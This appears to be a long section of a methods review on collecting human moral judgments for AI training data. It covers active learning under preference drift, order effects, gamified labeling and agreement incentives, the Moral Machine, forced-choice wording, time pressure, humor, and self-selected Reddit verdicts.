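Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, deliberately ask about near-ties, concentrating on pairs where the data don't yet show which of the two has the higher score. Their formula already allows for random variation in the answers, so such variation is not an objection to this approach. But their analysis assumes that all the answers reflect one fixed set of weights. If the weights change, or if earlier cases push the answers in a consistent direction, judgments of near-ties will suffer most.

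People's actual answers fit this pattern. In both kidney studies, they changed their minds most often on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer again in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called it much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better. There were only 75 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

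Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that active learning relies on assumptions that moral judgments may violate. The method assumes that preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, that the algorithm uses the right kind of model, and that answers contain little noise. Because earlier answers determine later questions, outdated answers can also lead the algorithm to ask about the wrong pairs.

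The test used simulated people who each answered up to 50 questions and changed their feature weights once while doing so. Some began to rely on a single feature, some began to use more features, and others switched to entirely new weights. With five features, a Bayesian form of active learning usually recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, active learning often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse.

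The Bayesian method kept its advantage when noise affected only the final choice between two patients, but lost most of it when the weights themselves varied from question to question. In the later kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, models fitted to one person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that real people's weights do change. Active learning can still work with real people. In 2023 Caroline Johnston and co-authors asked Mechanical Turk workers how hospitals should prioritize COVID-19 patients, and actively chosen questions did better than random ones.

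Active learning also makes degradation harder to detect. As the algorithm learns, it selects closer and closer calls, which raise the flip rate even if people's judgment hasn't worsened. A developer who uses active learning should choose some questions at random throughout and measure consistency on those.

Pairs with a clear difference in quality can be useful too, not only near-ties. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Models trained on these pairs matched or beat models trained on standard datasets, with as little as a sixth of the labeled data. The tests measured only the trained models' performance, so they can't show how well the method would work for contested moral cases, where clear pairs may miss the trade-offs that matter.

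### What each remedy can and can't do

The usual precaution is to give each labeler the cases in a different random order, so that no case benefits from always coming early or always following a grave one. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* notes that drift in labelers' standards then shifts the labels for all groups of items alike, so comparisons between groups are safer than overall rates.

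But random order spreads carryover across the cases without removing it. Switch averaged 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second, so the overall average was 3.7. Recruiting more participants would not bring it back to 3.2. Carryover can still distort comparisons between cases, because judgments of some cases are easier to influence than others. Push and Switch were 2.3 points apart when people saw each one first, but only about 1.6 points apart overall. Random order can also make labelers disagree more, since they judge the same case after seeing different ones.

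With few labelers, random ordering can still put the grave case before the mild one for most of them. A balanced order prevents this. With two cases, half the labelers see A first and half see B first. With ten cases, ten well-chosen orders can place each case once in every position and once immediately after every other case. Balancing doesn't stop one case from influencing the verdict on the next, but the developer can measure that influence by comparing verdicts on the same case when it follows different cases.

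To avoid carryover between similar cases, the developer has to give them to different people or at least place them in different sessions. Judgments of each case alone are the better guide if the model will handle cases one at a time, but if it should treat similar cases alike, people may judge them better after seeing them together.

Changing the order of cases doesn't solve the problem of rare wrongs, since Levari and colleagues showed students the proposals in random order and the problem still occurred. A more promising approach is to keep the mix constant by adding older harmful answers to each batch. Raising the share of harmful answers from 5% to 30% in a batch of 1,000 requires adding 357 more. That costs money and exposes labelers to more unpleasant material. It also only keeps the standard where it was and doesn't correct it if it was wrong.

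Anchoring examples are reference cases with agreed labels. They let labelers compare each new case with a fixed set instead of with whatever they saw last. *The Annotator Calibration Gap* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, recommends 20 to 50 anchors, including clear cases on both sides and many borderline ones. However, a set of extreme examples could make ordinary wrongs look mild. Anchors also push labelers toward the developer's verdicts, which is appropriate for applying a written rule but not for finding out what people think.

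In recalibration, labelers periodically judge the same cases, compare their answers and discuss the differences. Doing this only before labeling starts may not be enough. The three Setswana speakers had two rounds of training and discussion beforehand, and their agreement still fell. Repeating the discussion should bring labels closer together, but labelers can also converge on the most confident person's view, so they should record their verdicts and reasons before they talk. If several labelers independently reject the same reference label, the developer should reconsider the label or the instructions before retraining them.

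## Whether to use points, ranks and prizes

After choosing the cases and their order, a designer still needs to keep people answering. Points, ranks and badges cost little, and volunteers on a public website may get no other reward. But players who want points will do whatever earns the most, which is rarely thinking hard about a moral case.

### What each game element rewards

| Element | How a player gets more of it | Likely effect on moral judgments |
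|---|---|---|
| Points per answer | Answering more cases | Less time per case |
| Countdown or speed bonus | Answering before reading everything | Verdicts that miss details |
| Points for matching other players | Guessing the popular answer | Fewer minority verdicts |
| Points for correct check items | Giving the developer's answer | More attention, but also conformity if the answer is debatable |
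| Levels and badges | Reaching the next threshold | More answers up to the threshold, then a reason to stop |
| Leaderboard | Answering more than other people | A few players supply much of the data |
| Daily streak | Coming back every day | Token answers on busy days |
| Prizes and game currency | Whatever the prize depends on | The same as for the rule behind the prize |

The last column is partly inference, because most experiments on game elements used tasks like describing pictures. There is some direct evidence on thresholds. *Qrowdsmith* (Maddalena, Ibáñez and colleagues) cites an experiment with 13,000 people in which reaching a fixed goal encouraged workers to leave.

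### More answers of about the same quality

To separate the effects of points, levels and leaderboards, Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, asked 273 people to type tags describing the mood of 15 abstract paintings. They randomly assigned each person a plain form, a points display, points with levels, or points with a leaderboard. Every tag earned 100 points, whether or not it fitted the painting. The leaderboard showed four invented rivals with scores worth 10, 30, 60 and 100 tags, and people reached new levels at those same scores. Two raters then scored how well the tags fitted, from 1 to 3.

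| Version | Average number of tags | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 54 | 1.44 |
| Points | 64 | 1.39 |
| Points and levels | 73 | 1.44 |
| Points and leaderboard | 76 | 1.42 |

The differences in quality were small enough to be due to chance. With about 70 people per group, the experiment would probably have detected a drop of 0.1 points, but not a much smaller one. People who typed more tags tended to type worse ones, with a correlation of −0.38. Some people may have traded quality for quantity, but the extra tags that the game elements produced did not measurably lower average quality.

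The game elements also didn't make the task more enjoyable. Intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake, averaged between 4.5 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale in all four groups. Mekler and colleagues conclude that the points worked like an outside reward, even though participants couldn't exchange them for anything.

Telling people why the work matters may do more for quality. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Mekler, Tuch and colleagues (2013, *Disassembling Gamification*) told about half of 172 people that their tags would help computers recognize the mood of images and so advance science. Points again raised the number of tags but not their quality. The explanation didn't change the number, but it raised the share of sensible tags from about 93% to 94%. People who received it also used more words for emotions, which the task asked for. The gain in sensible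 tags is tiny, and less certain than the published test suggests, because the test treated each tag, rather than each person, as a separate observation.

In this earlier experiment, points raised intrinsic motivation, but only among people who hadn't heard about the scientific purpose. Everyone in the 2017 experiment heard that their tags would improve image recognition, which may be why points didn't raise intrinsic motivation there.

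### When games improve accuracy

Some experiments found that people did better work with game elements. In most of them, either people earned rewards for accuracy or the more accurate people stayed longer.

In *Experiments on Motivational Feedback for Crowdsourced Workers* (2013), Lee, Dugan and colleagues had IBM employees match Twitter accounts to colleagues for six months, without pay. They randomly assigned each employee to one of seven displays, and 437 employees made at least one match. The matches were correct 75% of the time with no feedback, 56% with plain statistics about progress and 79% with game elements. Accuracy was 89% with levels alone and 86% with a leaderboard alone, but only 60% with both. Lee and colleagues suspect that some people in the last group enjoyed the game and ignored the task. One person who cheated admitted ignoring the task.

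These percentages pool all matches, so a few enthusiasts have a large effect on them. People who made more than ten matches were right 84% of the time, and everyone else 39%. A leaderboard that keeps accurate people coming back will raise the pooled accuracy even if nobody becomes more careful.

The reported gains from Wordsmith, an image-labeling game, are also hard to interpret. In *Improving Paid Microtasks through Gamification and Adaptive Furtherance Incentives*, Feyisetan, Simperl and colleagues paid crowdworkers two cents to label one image, either on a plain form or in the game. The plain form stopped after that image, but players could continue without further pay and labeled 32 images on average. The game produced more overlap with a reference list of keywords (52.5% versus 42.9%) and more agreement between workers (37.7% versus 5.7%). But the game gave bonus points for matching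 known keywords, and it collected 34 times as many keywords for the same 200 images, which gave workers many more chances to agree.

A second experiment used 2,200 images and paid ten cents for labelling eleven of them. Players still did more than twice as much work as people using the plain form, but the overlap was 41 to 47% in the three versions of the game and 48% on the plain form. Wordsmith therefore produced cheaper labels, but the two experiments together don't show that it produced better ones.

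Prize money can strengthen a leaderboard's incentive to be accurate. Jin, Carman and Xie, in *A Little Competition Never Hurt Anyone's Relevance Assessments*, had crowdworkers judge how relevant documents were to a search. Showing them a leaderboard improved their performance, provided the best workers could win a bonus.

The evidence on whether game elements improve quality is mixed. Maddalena and colleagues cite a review by Morschheuser and co-authors in which game elements were associated with more contributions and better accuracy than payment alone. But Mekler and colleagues cite an experiment by Goh and Lee in which people preferred game versions of a tagging task but produced better tags with the plain version. Differences in what the games rewarded could explain much of this disagreement.

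### Preference data from a strategy game

Players have already supplied preference comparisons for training AI in return for game currency. For *GameLabel-10K*, Zhou (2024) worked with the developer of Armchair Commander, a mobile strategy game in which players can watch advertisements to earn currency. For three weeks, players could instead earn it by choosing which of two AI-generated images better matched a written description. About 6,000 of their 16,000 answers were to check items, in which one of the images came from an entirely different description. Players earned currency according to their accuracy on these items, and the system permanently returned poor performers to the advertisements.

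The 188 players averaged 74% accuracy on the check items. Because the worst players had to leave early, the average label came from someone who was 83% accurate. If all the errors came from random guessing, 34% of answers were guesses, since half of guesses are right by luck. The roughly 10,000 labels would then be worth about $10{,}000 \times 0.66^2 \approx 4{,}400$ careful ones. The labels were still cheap, because Zhou estimated the lost advertising revenue at about $8. Zhou suspects that many players didn't read the descriptions closely, and suggests a timer that prevents instant answers.

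The concentration of answers in a few players would be a bigger problem for moral questions. Sixteen players made nearly half the labels, and one player labeled more than 2,000 images. If people differ in how strict they are, an average over all answers mostly reflects the strictness of the busiest players. For $n$ people who give $m$ answers on average, with a standard deviation of $s$, the effective number of people is about

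$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(s/m)^2}$$

In GameLabel-10K, $m$ was 87 and $s$ was 194, so the 188 players would reveal about as much about players' general strictness as 31 equally active ones. If one player gives an eighth of all answers and marks every borderline reply harmless, while everyone else is evenly split, that player alone raises the share of "harmless" answers from 50% to 56%.

A developer can limit how many answers each person gives, or keep all the answers and weight each person equally. Equal weighting is less precise, because someone who gave three hasty answers counts as much as someone who gave 300 careful ones. A limit also leaves players little to compete for on a leaderboard that counts answers, which is a good reason not to have such a leaderboard.

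In GameLabel-10K, Zhou removed the option to declare a tie because some players chose it even when one image was clearly better. Removing it also made indecision harder to record, and moral datasets need to record indecision. A designer can keep the option and discourage its misuse by making a tie take as long as any other answer and including check items on which a tie is clearly wrong.

### Points for agreeing with others

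Most of the tasks above had answers that researchers could check, at least on some items. Contested moral questions have no such answers, so a game that scores each verdict has to reward volume, speed or agreement. Agreement looks the most like quality, and image-labeling games have long given points for it. This works for images because the easiest word for two strangers to agree on usually describes something in the picture. On a moral question, points for agreement would reward players for choosing the popular verdict.

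Suppose a player earns one point for matching another player chosen at random. This player privately favors B but expects 80% of people to choose A. Answering A earns 0.8 points on average and answering B earns 0.2, so honesty costs 0.6 points. If the player expects a share $q$ to choose A, the cost of honestly answering B is

$$q-(1-q)=2q-1$$

People who favor B can expect to lose only 0.1 points by answering honestly if they think 55% will choose A, but 0.9 points if they think 95% will. The pressure to answer dishonestly is therefore strongest on people who think almost nobody shares their view.

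If 20% of people favor B and 30% of that group switch to A, the recorded minority falls to 14%. The chance that two random players agree rises from 68% to 76%, so a developer who measures quality by agreement will think the data have improved. The usual correction for answers given at random would make the error worse, because it lowers a minority's recorded share further.

The error can also grow over time. If the game shows players the results, they will expect 86% to choose A in the next round, and B's supporters will expect to lose 0.72 points by answering honestly, up from 0.6. People can be wrong about what others think, too. Suppose 60% privately favor B, but everyone believes that most people favor A. If 30% of B's supporters answer A instead, only 42% will answer B, and the data will wrongly show that most people favor A.

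The 30% in these examples is invented, and none of the experiments above measured how many people would change a moral verdict for points. Many people might refuse, especially on questions they care about. Still, people in Mekler and colleagues' experiment typed up to 40% more tags for points they couldn't exchange for anything, and persuading people to change their answer on a borderline case may be even easier.

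Researchers have noticed the same risk in other kinds of labeling. In *Quest for quality*, a review of 56 papers on game elements in the labeling of AI training data, Krohmann, Rank and colleagues (2025) warn that players scored by agreement may look for the answer most others would give instead of the correct one. Maddalena and colleagues point out that agreement can't measure a worker's quality on subjective tasks, because workers don't need to fully agree on them.

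A reward that reveals other people's answers has a similar problem. One of the rewards in *Qrowdsmith* let workers see another worker's answer to the same question, and agreement rose among those who accepted the reward. On a counting task, seeing another answer may help people catch mistakes. On a moral question, it would make it impossible to tell whether two people reached the same verdict independently. The Moral Machine shows visitors how their answers compare with other users' answers. Such comparisons could create some of the same pressure to agree, even without points, if people see them before they finish answering.

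### Pay has side effects too

Pay per task also rewards speed, so it can be unfair to compare points with having no incentive at all. Most labelers need some reason to take part, so developers have to choose among the available incentives.

Maddalena and colleagues compared several game elements with 800 crowdworkers, who counted objects such as cars and bicycles in street photos. The workers had to complete either one or eleven photos for a fixed payment and could then continue without pay. Nearly all did at least one more. With game elements, workers completed about 10% more unpaid photos in total, but a handful of enthusiasts accounted for the increase, and the typical worker did no more than without the game elements.

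In four of the eight groups, workers who tried to leave got an offer to complete eleven more photos for an extra reward:

| Reward | Workers who got the offer | Workers who finished the extra photos |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | 96 | 35% |
| 11 points | 95 | 18% |
| A special badge | 93 | 17% |
| Seeing another worker's answers | 91 | 8% |

Quality fell after workers accepted an offer. Both quality and agreement between workers fell most among those who accepted money. Maddalena and colleagues conclude that game rewards damage quality less than cash bonuses do, but that letting people continue without a reward works better than either.

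These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward. The people who accepted money were different from those who accepted badges, and everyone who accepted had already done at least eleven photos, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. The overall differences were also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, average quality was between roughly 0.69 and 0.72 in all eight groups.

The figures support recruiting more people instead of persuading the same ones to stay. Each 50-pence bonus bought about 20 additional photos, including those done by people who accepted the offer and then gave up. The original 50 pence bought about 21 photos from each worker in that group. A new worker therefore costs about the same per photo and adds an independent view, which matters more for moral judgments than for counting cars.

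Hourly pay removes the financial reason to rush, and game elements can be added to it. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, paid students by the hour to label how clearly Mount Fuji was visible in webcam images. Over seven sessions with 22 labelers, some groups could see a leaderboard and a display of their shared progress. The closest comparison is between two remote sessions:

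| | With game elements | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 8 | 7 |
| Typical active time per labeler | 118 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Labels per active hour | 397 | 415 |
| Exact agreement with a reference label | 50% | 51% |

People worked longer with the game elements but no faster, and about as consistently. However, Bible and colleagues didn't assign people at random and don't claim that the game caused the longer work. The session with game elements was open for 4.1 hours and the plain session for 2.9. Server failures also disrupted the start of the plain session, and nobody recorded who looked at the leaderboard. Agreement was a weak test of quality too, because the reference labels came from one person, who changed 54% of the exact labels when judging some of the same images again about three months later.

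Hourly pay with a modest progress display looks safer for moral judgments than giving pay or points for each answer, though no experiment described here compared the two approaches on moral questions. Fairness matters too. Krohmann and colleagues report concerns that games can encourage people to do more work for less pay, and a developer who saves money this way may be getting unpaid labor from the most eager players.

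### Rewarding participation and explanation

A designer can give everyone who finishes a set of 20 cases the same number of points, whatever their verdicts, with a daily limit on sets and no bonus for speed. Some players will still rush, so the form needs a minimum time per case and a few check items with obvious answers.

A progress bar can show how much of the set is left without ranking anyone. Krohmann and colleagues count showing progress and telling people what their work is for among the better-established ideas in their review. The purpose needs neutral wording, because "Help us make AI safer" might lead some people to mark more replies harmful. A better message is "Your answers help researchers understand how people judge these cases", which invites an honest opinion.

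Some games delay part of the reward until an answer's quality can be assessed. In one design that Krohmann and colleagues describe, players get a few points immediately and a digital egg that hatches later. This works if an expert eventually establishes the right answer. If the assessment depends on other players' votes instead, the delayed part still rewards agreement.

Rewarding explanations could encourage people to think about a case, and their reasons would help a developer distinguish a change of mind from noise. But rewarding length would encourage padding, and rewarding reasons that a reviewer finds convincing would favor the reviewer's opinions. It would be better to reward anyone who names a fact of the case and explains how it affected their verdict. A developer could apply this rule to a random tenth of answers. None of the experiments above tested points for explanations, so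 this design needs a pilot.

A designer who wants a guessing game can separate the guess from the judgment. Players first give their own verdict for no points, then earn points if they correctly predict what most others will say. Only the verdicts go into the training data. Some people may still adjust their verdict to match the prediction they expect to make, so the designer should also collect verdicts from a group that is never asked to predict.

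A developer can test whether a points system changes moral judgments by randomly assigning people to judge the same cases with or without it. The most useful comparison is the size of the minority on each case, because agreement can rise for the wrong reason. For a single case, detecting a fall in the minority from 20% to 14% with 80% probability requires about 610 people in each group. Using many cases reduces the number of people needed, as long as the analysis accounts for each person giving several answers.

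## Whether to present moral questions as entertainment

Developers can also get people to answer without pay by making the questions themselves fun. A popular quiz can reach far more people than a paid study, but visitors looking for fun may read less, answer faster or treat a grim case as a joke. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website where people decide whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail.

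### Forty million answers

Awad and Dsouza, two of the site's builders, write in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the team modeled it on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. They had planned a small survey to accompany a research paper, but the site crashed half an hour after its launch in June 2016. It later reached the front page of Reddit twice, and popular streamers recorded themselves playing it for their fans. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 2.3 million people had made 39.61 million decisions by December 2017.

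A visitor sees two possible outcomes of a crash and clicks the one they find preferable. For example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the light, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy in the car. After 13 dilemmas, the site shows which character the visitor spared most and sacrificed most, and how much factors such as age mattered to them compared with the average user. Visitors can share this summary and play again as often as they like.

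Each session contains two dilemmas on each of six themes (gender, age, fitness, social status, number of lives, and humans or pets) and one entirely random dilemma. There are about 26 million possible combinations, so hardly anyone sees the same dilemma twice.

Awad and colleagues tried to limit boredom and carryover between dilemmas. They added characters such as criminals and doctors mostly to make the dilemmas less repetitive. After each choice, visitors had to wait through a brief animation meant to let them clear their minds. They also balanced the order of the dilemmas across sessions and randomized which side each outcome appeared on. The average visitor made about 17 decisions, little more than one session's worth, so tiredness was probably a minor problem for most people.

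Visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In dilemmas about age, they spared the young about 75% of the time, 49 percentage points more often than the old. If a fifth of all clicks were coin flips, the true gap would be $49/0.8 \approx 61$ points. Random clicking would shrink the other gaps by the same proportion, so it would not change the ranking of the factors. But if the playful format pushes people toward particular answers, the ranking could be wrong.

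### What comparisons within the game can show

Awad and colleagues checked their results by comparing different parts of the data:

| Comparison | Result | Why a problem could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 13 positions in a session | Very similar preferences | Carryover in opposite directions cancels out |
| Outcomes on the left and on the right | Very similar preferences | People who always click left weaken the preferences on both sides equally |
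| With and without reading a description | Stronger preferences with it | More careful people may be more likely to read it |
| Computers and phones | Some differences, none very large | Different people use different devices |
| First completed sessions and all data | Same direction and order of preferences | The two sets of answers overlap |

The main test for carryover compares answers by a dilemma's position in the session. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine preferences separately for each position, from the first dilemma to the thirteenth. The preferences didn't weaken toward the end, as they would have if visitors had become much more careless. This is good evidence against a steep decline within 13 dilemmas, but not much evidence about people who played many sessions.

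This test could miss carryover from one dilemma to the next. Suppose people spare the young 75% of the time when they have seen no other dilemma, 80% after one in which a child died, and 70% after one in which an elderly person died. If both kinds of earlier dilemma are equally common, the average is 75% at every position. A better test would compare answers to dilemmas about age that followed different dilemmas, and the dataset should be large enough for this.

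By default, visitors saw only pictures and had to click a button to read a description of the characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that visitors' true preferences may be stronger than the published ones, because some who skipped the description may have misread the pictures. But those who read it may have been more careful people. Either way, the difference between the two groups suggests that pictures alone may not be enough.

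The researchers also worried that people might change their answers after seeing their summary, so they analyzed first sessions separately. But first sessions probably make up much of the data, since the average visitor made few decisions. Comparing each returning visitor's second session with their first would better test whether the summary changed their answers.

Awad and colleagues removed 33,838 answers that had taken more than 30 minutes, fewer than one in a thousand. They list no minimum time, though people playing for fun seem more likely to answer too quickly than too slowly.

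The answers clearly weren't just random clicking, because countries culturally closer to the United States also tended to have preferences more similar to those of the United States, with a correlation of 0.49. But if the playful format shifted answers equally everywhere, the differences between countries would remain. The data can't show how the same people would have answered a plain questionnaire, because every answer came from inside the game.

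### Forced choice is a separate problem

The Moral Machine makes people choose who dies and gives them no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters with a plain survey of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They asked everyone whether cars should save men or women, the young or the old, and so on, but only one randomly assigned group could also choose to treat both equally.

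In the forced version, 87.7% chose to save women over men. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. Most people who picked women in the forced version probably had only a slight preference, or picked them because they had to pick someone. A forced choice records which option people prefer but not how strongly, so a weak preference that only breaks a tie can look like a firm principle.

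The wording of the third option also mattered. In their reply, the original researchers noted that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray had tested a more neutral option with another 843 people, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. For half of the questions, this lowered the share choosing equality by 16 to 27 percentage points. Even so, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender.

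The researchers also replied that visitors could express a belief in equality by ignoring age or gender in their choices. If everyone had done this, those factors would have had no effect. This is true of the averages, but ignoring those factors would be hard for visitors, who would need to notice the pattern across dilemmas and find another reason for each choice.

The reply also presented new data from the site. After judging 13 dilemmas, 585,531 visitors used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment in the middle. Their answers confirmed the strong preferences for saving humans, more lives, younger people and people who cross legally. For gender and fitness, the most common answer was equal treatment, consistent with the weak preferences in the game. The one clear mismatch was social status, where people had favored high-status characters in the dilemmas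 but mostly chose equal treatment on the slider. The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers.

These results help separate the effect of forced choice from that of entertainment:

| Results for gender | Forced choice | Equality possible |
|---|---|---|
| Plain survey | 88% save women | 98% choose equality |
| Moral Machine | Weak preference for women | Equality is the most common answer |

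Bigman and Gray's forced-choice version produced much the same pattern of preferences as the Moral Machine, without cartoons or a shareable summary. This suggests that the playful format didn't create the pattern. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and the survey and the game also differed in their participants and questions. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, and they asked about general rules, one factor at a time.

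The preference for women was also much stronger in the plain survey. Careless clicking could have weakened it in the game, but so could the other details of each crash. For example, a visitor who slightly favors women may still save a man because he is crossing legally. Bigman and Gray's survey therefore shows that the answer options strongly affect people's answers, but not how much the entertainment does.

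Moral questions used to train AI should include an option for equal treatment or indifference wherever that would be a reasonable answer, whether they appear in a game or in a plain form where labelers compare two chatbot answers.

### Quick answers can be different answers

People playing for fun may decide quickly. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) found that time pressure changes choices in a consistent direction. They adapted the Moral Machine's pictures and gave people either five or 30 seconds to choose whether to save one pedestrian or one passenger. In the first study, 21.5% of the five-second group sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of the 30-second group.

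The gap could be partly due to which answers the researchers excluded. They removed people in the hurried group who took too long and people in the other group who answered in under seven seconds, in total a quarter of the 807 participants. If quick deciders tend to protect pedestrians even without time pressure, removing them from only one group would exaggerate the effect.

A laboratory study with 128 people in Denmark avoided this problem by keeping everyone in the analysis. Each person made 84 decisions, with a seven-second loading screen between dilemmas. When participants judged as observers, the hurried group sacrificed pedestrians 39% of the time, compared with 50% for the other group. The order of presentation had no measurable effect.

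Time pressure therefore probably shifts these verdicts, by an amount that depends on the dilemma and the person's perspective. This means a designer can't assume that hasty answers are merely noisier, although the results don't show that visitors to the Moral Machine made the same error, because it had no countdown. A simple precaution is to record response times and compare each person's quick and slow answers on randomly assigned cases. But people may also slow down when a case is difficult, so isolating the effect of speed would require randomly assigning different time limits.

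### When people laugh at the dilemma

Some moral dilemmas are funny even without a playful website. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, asked students about two trolley problems. When the case involved pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, 63% said they laughed at least a little, compared with 33% when it involved flipping a switch. The students also judged pushing the man to be more wrong than flipping the switch.

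Bauman and colleagues worry that people who are amused by a dilemma don't engage fully with the moral issue. People tend to find a violation funny when it also seems harmless, for instance because it is absurd. They may then pay less attention to the victims to avoid spoiling their good mood. The researchers would still use such dilemmas, but they warn against basing general theories of morality on them.

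A person can laugh at an absurd story and still think hard about it, so laughter doesn't prove that someone judged carelessly. A stronger test is to amuse some people and not others before they judge the same case. Valdesolo and DeSteno did this with 79 people in *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (2006). Some watched five minutes of the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*, and the rest watched part of a documentary about a Spanish village. Afterwards, 10 of the 41 who saw the comedy thought it appropriate to push the man off the footbridge, compared with 3 of the 38 who saw the documentary. The comedy made no significant difference to judgments of the switch case.

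This is weak evidence because it depends on so few people. The difference was 16 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 32. If one person in the comedy group had answered the other way, the result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Related research also gives reason to doubt the comedy result. de la Viña et al. (2015) contrast it with an experiment in which people who drank something sweet made much the same moral judgments as people who drank water. Knobe (2024), in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don’t Have Much Impact on Judgments*, says a key lesson of psychology's replication crisis is that brief changes such as background music or an induced emotion usually have little effect. But a comedy clip may affect people differently from a sweet drink, so only a larger repeat of the original experiment could settle whether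 the comedy result holds.

Any effect of a funny introduction may also fade quickly. Valdesolo and DeSteno used only two moral dilemmas because they expected that reading about a series of violations would soon spoil people's good mood. If they are right, a joke on the welcome page would matter less than jokes inside the cases, which can keep people amused throughout and also change what a case seems to be about.

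A designer can therefore make the welcome page cheerful but should keep the cases serious. A joke in a chatbot answer has to stay, because it is part of what labelers are judging. The designer should remove any absurd details added to hold labelers' interest.

### What fits into a quiz

A fun format can also limit which questions a designer asks. In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques argues that the Moral Machine is built around the wrong question. A driver in a crash makes a single choice, but a car's software applies a rule to everyone, and a choice that seems acceptable once may be terrible as a rule. If every car swerved away from children and toward old people, a supermarket parking lot would become too dangerous for the old, and if cars spared only people who cross legally, the penalty for jaywalking could be death.

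Jaques also objects that the game's labels encourage prejudice. If the only visible difference between two people is that one is a doctor and the other is homeless, visitors have little else to base their choice on. Even an accurate record of their choices may then be a poor guide to what they think a car should do.

This problem would remain if the same pictures appeared on a gray form without animations. Jaques doesn't object to fun itself, and ends by asking whether someone could build an equally enjoyable game about the consequences of general rules. Such a game could show visitors how a thousand crashes under their rule would affect a town, then let them revise the rule. The playful format might then even improve their judgments.

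In the interview *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Edmond Awad defends games as a way to involve the public. Awad says that a large audience lets researchers vary many factors at once, and that people who take part feel included and learn how hard these decisions are. Awad adds that the team never planned to program cars directly from the votes, and that policymakers should ignore public opinion on some points, such as favoring people of high status. However, making the site popular required compromises that were "not ideal for a scientific experiment", including very little text and few questions about the participants.

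Some evidence suggests that people did think about the game. Awad and Dsouza describe Reddit users who tried to turn their choices into general rules, and YouTubers who grew more troubled as new dilemmas conflicted with the rules they had made. These people chose to discuss the site in public, so the typical visitor may have thought less about it. Fans may also have watched a streamer's choices before making their own, which would make their answers less independent.

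Whether a large audience is worth these compromises depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose that opinion on a case is almost evenly split and the playful format shifts the result by a share $b$. The typical error of $n$ unbiased answers is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so even an unlimited number of playful answers is only as accurate as

$$n=\frac{0.25}{b^2}$$

unbiased ones:

| Shift caused by the playful format | Unbiased answers with the same typical error |
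|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2,500 |
| 2 points | 625 |
| 5 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 25 |

Answers from a huge audience are more useful for comparing countries or cases than for settling a single case, because a shift that affects every country or case equally cancels out in the comparison. Millions of answers also let researchers study combinations of factors that a small survey could not cover.

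### When people choose what to judge

The Moral Machine assigned dilemmas at random, so visitors couldn't look for the strangest ones. The site also had separate modes for creating dilemmas and browsing those made by other visitors, but Awad and colleagues left both out of their analysis. Many other sources of moral judgments let people choose which questions to answer, so people may seek out novel ones.

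On AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum with more than 22 million subscribers, people ask whether they were in the wrong, as they do on the forum behind the longer ETHICS stories. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer dataset of 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and 684,360 direct replies. The dataset keeps the individual verdicts, not only the majority's, so it also shows how much people disagreed.

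Before a verdict enters such a dataset, someone decides that a quarrel is worth posting and writes a title that may attract readers. Readers then decide which posts to open and whether to reply. A disagreement about the dishes may get little attention, while a ruined wedding gets hundreds of replies. A model trained on the most popular posts would learn more about unusual conflicts than about common ones.

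Choosing what to judge can also distort the verdict on a single post. Suppose that a share $p$ of readers think the poster was wrong, and that these readers are $r$ times as likely to reply as the others. Their share of the replies is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+1-p}$$

If 40% of readers think the poster was wrong and they are twice as likely to reply as other readers, they write 57% of the replies. The minority view among readers becomes the majority view among replies, even though everyone answered honestly and carefully. Collecting more replies would not correct this.

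The direction of this error on the real forum is unclear. In Russo and colleagues' data, verdicts for the poster outnumbered verdicts against by more than two to one. Sympathetic readers may reply more often, but people may also post mostly when they expect support, or most posters may have done nothing wrong. Commenters can read earlier replies first, so their verdicts aren't independent.

Russo and colleagues wanted to test language models that had probably seen the forum during training, so they had a model rewrite each post and kept only those it no longer recognized as coming from there. This heavy filtering left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, but it doesn't correct for who chose to reply. The commenters also judged the original posts while the models judged the rewritten versions, which may lack details that influenced the commenters.

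These problems matter most where people disagree. On the most divisive dilemmas, the best-performing group of models differed from humans by about 30 percentage points on average in the share of favorable verdicts. Some of that gap could come from the data instead of the models. In the example above, selective replies alone moved the human share by 17 points.

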